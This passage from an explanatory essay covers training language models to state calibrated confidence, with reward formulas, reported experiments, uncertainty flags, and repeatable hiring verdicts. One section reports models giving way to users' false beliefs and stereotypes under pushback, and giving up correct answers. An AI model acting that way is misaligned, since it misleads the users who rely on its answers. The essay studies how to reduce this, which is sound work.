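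The remedy is to add a point for a right answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) combines such a point with the Brier penalty. With honest confidence, the average reward is then

p − p(1 − p) = p²,

which is never negative and rises with p, so the model always gains by trying to answer correctly. But the size of the penalty matters. If the developer doubles it, the average reward becomes p − 2p(1 − p) = 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below 50%. The model then does better by giving up on hard questions.

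Tan and colleagues tested this on questions that require a model to combine facts from several documents, after removing two of the documents at random.

| Reward for Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Right answers and Brier penalty | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Right answers and doubled Brier penalty | 53% | 23% | 10% |
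| Right answers and logarithmic penalty | 20% | 6% | 2% |

The doubled penalty cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the formula would suggest. But the same reward did almost no harm on one set of mathematics problems and reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another. One reward without this flaw still lowered accuracy from 53% to 33% on the easy problems in the second set.

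The combined reward is closely related to the penalty that Kalai and colleagues proposed for wrong answers in tests, which is t/(1 − t) points for a threshold t. A stated confidence of c can stand in for a whole series of such tests, with the model answering wherever t is below c and declining elsewhere. If the developer averages the scores over all thresholds, giving threshold t a weight of 2(1 − t), a right answer earns

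∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 2c − c²

points, and a wrong answer loses

∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) × t/(1 − t) dt = c²

points. This is exactly the reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, because 2c − c² equals 1 − (1 − c)². Tan and colleagues prove that other weights also give rewards under which a model never gains by giving up. By choosing the weights, a developer can make it cheaper for the model to err towards too much or too little confidence.

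### Does the improvement last on new questions?

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled comparison of confidence rewards at Cohere Labs, the research group of a Canadian AI company, starting from the same model each time. Their own method asks the model for two estimates. Before reasoning, the model estimates how likely it is to solve the problem, and the reward compares this estimate with its success rate over several attempts. After answering, it estimates how likely that particular answer is to be right, and the reward compares this estimate with whether the answer was correct.

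The table gives results for a model with 30 billion parameters trained on mathematics problems with numerical answers, so the last three rows test it on new kinds of question. The figures for CALIBER and the Brier reward use the confidence the model states after answering.

| Questions | Right answers only: accuracy / ECE | With Brier reward: accuracy / ECE | CALIBER: accuracy / ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
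| Mathematics | 83% / 0.16 | 83% / 0.03 | 82% / 0.02 |
| Science (GPQA) | 60% / 0.40 | 43% / 0.13 | 58% / 0.03 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 57% / 0.42 | 56% / 0.14 | 57% / 0.11 |
| Obscure facts (SimpleQA) | 5% / 0.94 | 5% / 0.44 | 5% / 0.40 |

CALIBER's accuracy on the mathematics problems was 1.6 points below that of the copy trained only for right answers. For a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, the loss was 0.9 points. The simpler Brier reward cost the larger model far more on the science questions, where its accuracy was 17 points lower. (The mathematics figures are slightly flattering for every method that trained the model, because the team used the same questions to choose which saved version to report.)

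These experiments also provide a kind of test that Kalai and colleagues' argument about grading lacked. Training only for right answers raised calibration error (ECE) in all eight comparisons, which covered two models and four sets of questions. On the obscure facts, the larger model was right 5% of the time and had an ECE of 0.94, which is possible only if it stated close to 100% confidence almost every time. A reward for right answers alone does not directly favour such high confidence, but it does not penalise it either.

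Models trained with a confidence reward were still badly overconfident on the obscure facts, so grading does not fully explain overconfidence. The smaller CALIBER model had an ECE of only 0.09 on the science questions, but its AUROC was 0.585, so its confidence scores would hardly help anyone decide which answers to check.

Wang and colleagues found a similar loss on new tasks when they reran five confidence-training methods on Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model. Training with the reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards* lowered the model's average ECE from 0.34 to 0.14 on mathematics, and from 0.47 to 0.31 on eight other sets of questions, such as trivia and reading comprehension.

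They argued that a model can't learn to use a confidence figure it almost never states. To fix this, they trained the model on examples before introducing the confidence reward. They collected 50 answers to each question and gave each answer a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 20 of the 50 answers are right, the success rate is 40%, so a right answer gets a target of 70%, a wrong one gets 20%, and the average target is still 40%. They then picked equal numbers of examples for each target, so that the model saw low figures as often as high ones. The model learned confidence from all the examples but copied reasoning only from the right answers.

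The extra stage lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on non-mathematical questions, and accuracy rose by almost two points on both. The other four methods also ended up at 0.17 to 0.19 on the non-mathematical questions. These results support the explanation, but a sizeable calibration error remains on unfamiliar tasks.

### Why not just rescale the figures?

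Training is expensive, so a developer might prefer to ask the model to check itself, or to use a formula to lower all its confidence figures. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared such methods, on five sets of factual questions, with its own method, which used the same reward as *Beyond Binary Rewards*.

| Method | Exactly right | ECE | Wrong answers with confidence above 50% |
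|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.5% | 0.357 | 88.5% |
| Ask the model whether its answer is true | 24.4% | 0.340 | 39.7% |
| Rescale all figures by one formula | 24.5% | 0.185 | 69.4% |
| Imitate examples with confidence figures | 21.1% | 0.226 | 7.3% |
| Train with the confidence reward | 27.4% | 0.036 | 3.2% |

The trained model's Brier score shows that its confidence varied usefully between questions. The last two columns don't establish this, because a model that stated its average accuracy on every question would also do well in them. In a separate evaluation, the trained model was right 35.8% of the time. Stating that figure every time would have given a Brier score of 0.358 × 0.642 = 0.230 (lower is better), but its actual score was 0.166, down from 0.504 before training.

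Guo and colleagues also compared the model's internal activity before and after training and found little change at the point where it states its confidence. They conclude that the original model already had some information about its reliability, and that training mainly taught the model to report this information. Bani-Harouni and colleagues reached a similar view after finding that a small separate program could estimate confidence from Llama-3-8B's internal activity almost as well as the trained model could state it, though the program did much worse on the medical and common-sense questions.

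### Letting a model signal doubt and look things up

Better confidence figures are useful if they guide what a model does next. Guo and colleagues let their trained model search for documents when its confidence was low, then answer again. It searched on 48% of questions and got 41.6% of all questions exactly right. A baseline that never searched got 25.9%, and one that always searched got 28.4%. On trivia, always searching lowered the baseline's score from 54.8% to 43.0%, perhaps because irrelevant documents led it away from answers it would otherwise have got right. The study doesn't report how the trained model did when it always searched, so its advantage could come from better timing of searches, better use of the documents, or both.

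The team also trained a version that writes a marker during its reasoning whenever it is unsure. A right answer scores 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer loses 2 points without the marker and scores 0 with it. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score is 7p − 2 without the marker and 3.5p with it, so using the marker gives a higher expected score when p is below 4/7, or about 57%.

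In one test, a system that combined the marker with a check of the model's internal activity flagged 576 of 653 wrong answers. Before training, the same approach flagged 128 of 848. About one in six flagged answers was correct. An employer could use such flags to decide which assessments to check personally, though the team tested only factual questions.

The team also reports that accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5% across six sets of questions. Much of this gain may come from formatting, because the original model gave a final answer in the required form only 58.9% of the time, while the trained one almost always did. Among replies in the required form, the original model's accuracy works out at about 30%, so the training may not have improved its knowledge or reasoning.

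### Resisting a user without ignoring corrections

All these experiments used questions with undisputed answers. Calibration training may not fix deference, because a model that states a well-calibrated confidence of 80% before an objection might still give way afterwards for no good reason.

Training a model to reason at length doesn't reliably stop it from giving way to users. Tang and colleagues gave a 25-turn test to two versions of Olmo-3-7B, an open model from 2025. One was an ordinary assistant and the other was trained to reason at length. Each failed to state the correct position at the start on 37 of the 100 questions that contained a false belief. On the other 63, the ordinary assistant eventually gave way on 53 and the reasoning version on 51. On requests based on a stereotype, the reasoning version gave way in 62 of 100 cases, compared with 44 for the ordinary assistant.

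The team also tested the pretrained version, which gave way on only eight of the stereotypes. This is weak evidence that post-training caused the problem, because the pretrained version's replies were repetitive and often did not engage with the user.

If a developer trained a model on conversations like these and rewarded it for holding its position, the model would do worse when real users are right, because the simulated user is always wrong. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 two-option questions right, and users object to 20 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones. The table shows what happens if every objection names the other option.

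| Invented model's response to objections | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives way half the time | 10 | 8 | 78 |
| Never gives way | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Rechecks and always finds the right answer | 0 | 16 | 96 |

The stubborn model gets two more answers right than the model that gives way at random, but it misses 16 corrections. Training conversations should therefore include users who are right, and the reward should depend on whether the final answer is correct, not on whether the model changed it. Developers could also score the model's confidence after the user objects. By the same mathematics as before, the model's best report would then be the probability that its answer is right given everything in the conversation, including the strength of the objection as evidence. This proposal follows from the scoring rule, but the confidence-training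 experiments above did not test it.

In Huang and Zhang's arithmetic test, recalculating after pushback seemed to help Claude Sonnet 4.6 correct its mistakes. Telling a model to recalculate before replying is therefore more promising than telling it to stand firm, but it helps less with a moral judgement or a job application, where there may be nothing to calculate.

Developers can also avoid training that makes the problem worse. Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison of warm and cold replies suggests that a friendly style makes models less accurate, although a cold assistant might put some users off. Tang and colleagues' outside test included GPT-5.6 Terra but not GPT-4o, so it can't show how much OpenAI's promised changes helped after the GPT-4o episode.

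### Making verdicts repeatable

If other people's requests change a model's answer by changing the order in which a chip adds numbers, fixing that order should prevent the change. An organisation can get closer to a fixed order by running an open model on its own machines, with the same chips, software and batch size every time. Open models gave identical answers in such conditions at temperature zero, which supports this remedy. Customers of a commercial service usually can't control its batches.

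Fixed settings make a decision reproducible, which is useful if a rejected applicant asks for an explanation, but they don't make it right. If a model would choose the wrong applicant in 60% of runs, temperature zero may make it choose the wrong applicant every time. Because a lower temperature can also make verdicts depend more on the prompt's wording, an employer would need to keep the wording fixed too, and should test a few alternatives first.

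Clearer criteria can reduce scatter earlier. If the prompt is "Grade this application out of ten", the model may weigh experience differently on each run. The employer could instead assign four points for relevant experience, three for qualifications and three for a work sample, and describe what earns each point. But if these criteria give too little credit to people who learned the job without a degree, the model will consistently score them too low. Repeatability alone is also not enough to judge a prompt by, because Yorke's label-only instructions made verdicts steadier partly by producing more ties.

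Sending uncertain cases to a person deals with scatter without hiding it. The employer could run each application five times and review any case in which the model's decision to interview or reject changes. If the model favours one decision 60% of the time, the chance that five runs disagree is

1 − 0.6⁵ − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.91,

so he would review about nine in ten such cases. If the model favours one decision 99% of the time, he would review about one in twenty. Most of his time would go to the borderline cases.

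Like majority voting, this check misses any mistake that the model repeats, such as the steady but poor grades in Tiwari's study. A second model from another company can reveal some of these mistakes, since different models often disagree on cases that each decides the same way every time, but both may have learned the same prejudice from similar text. To find such a prejudice, the employer also has to review a random sample of the steady decisions, and the reviewer should grade each application before seeing the model's verdict.
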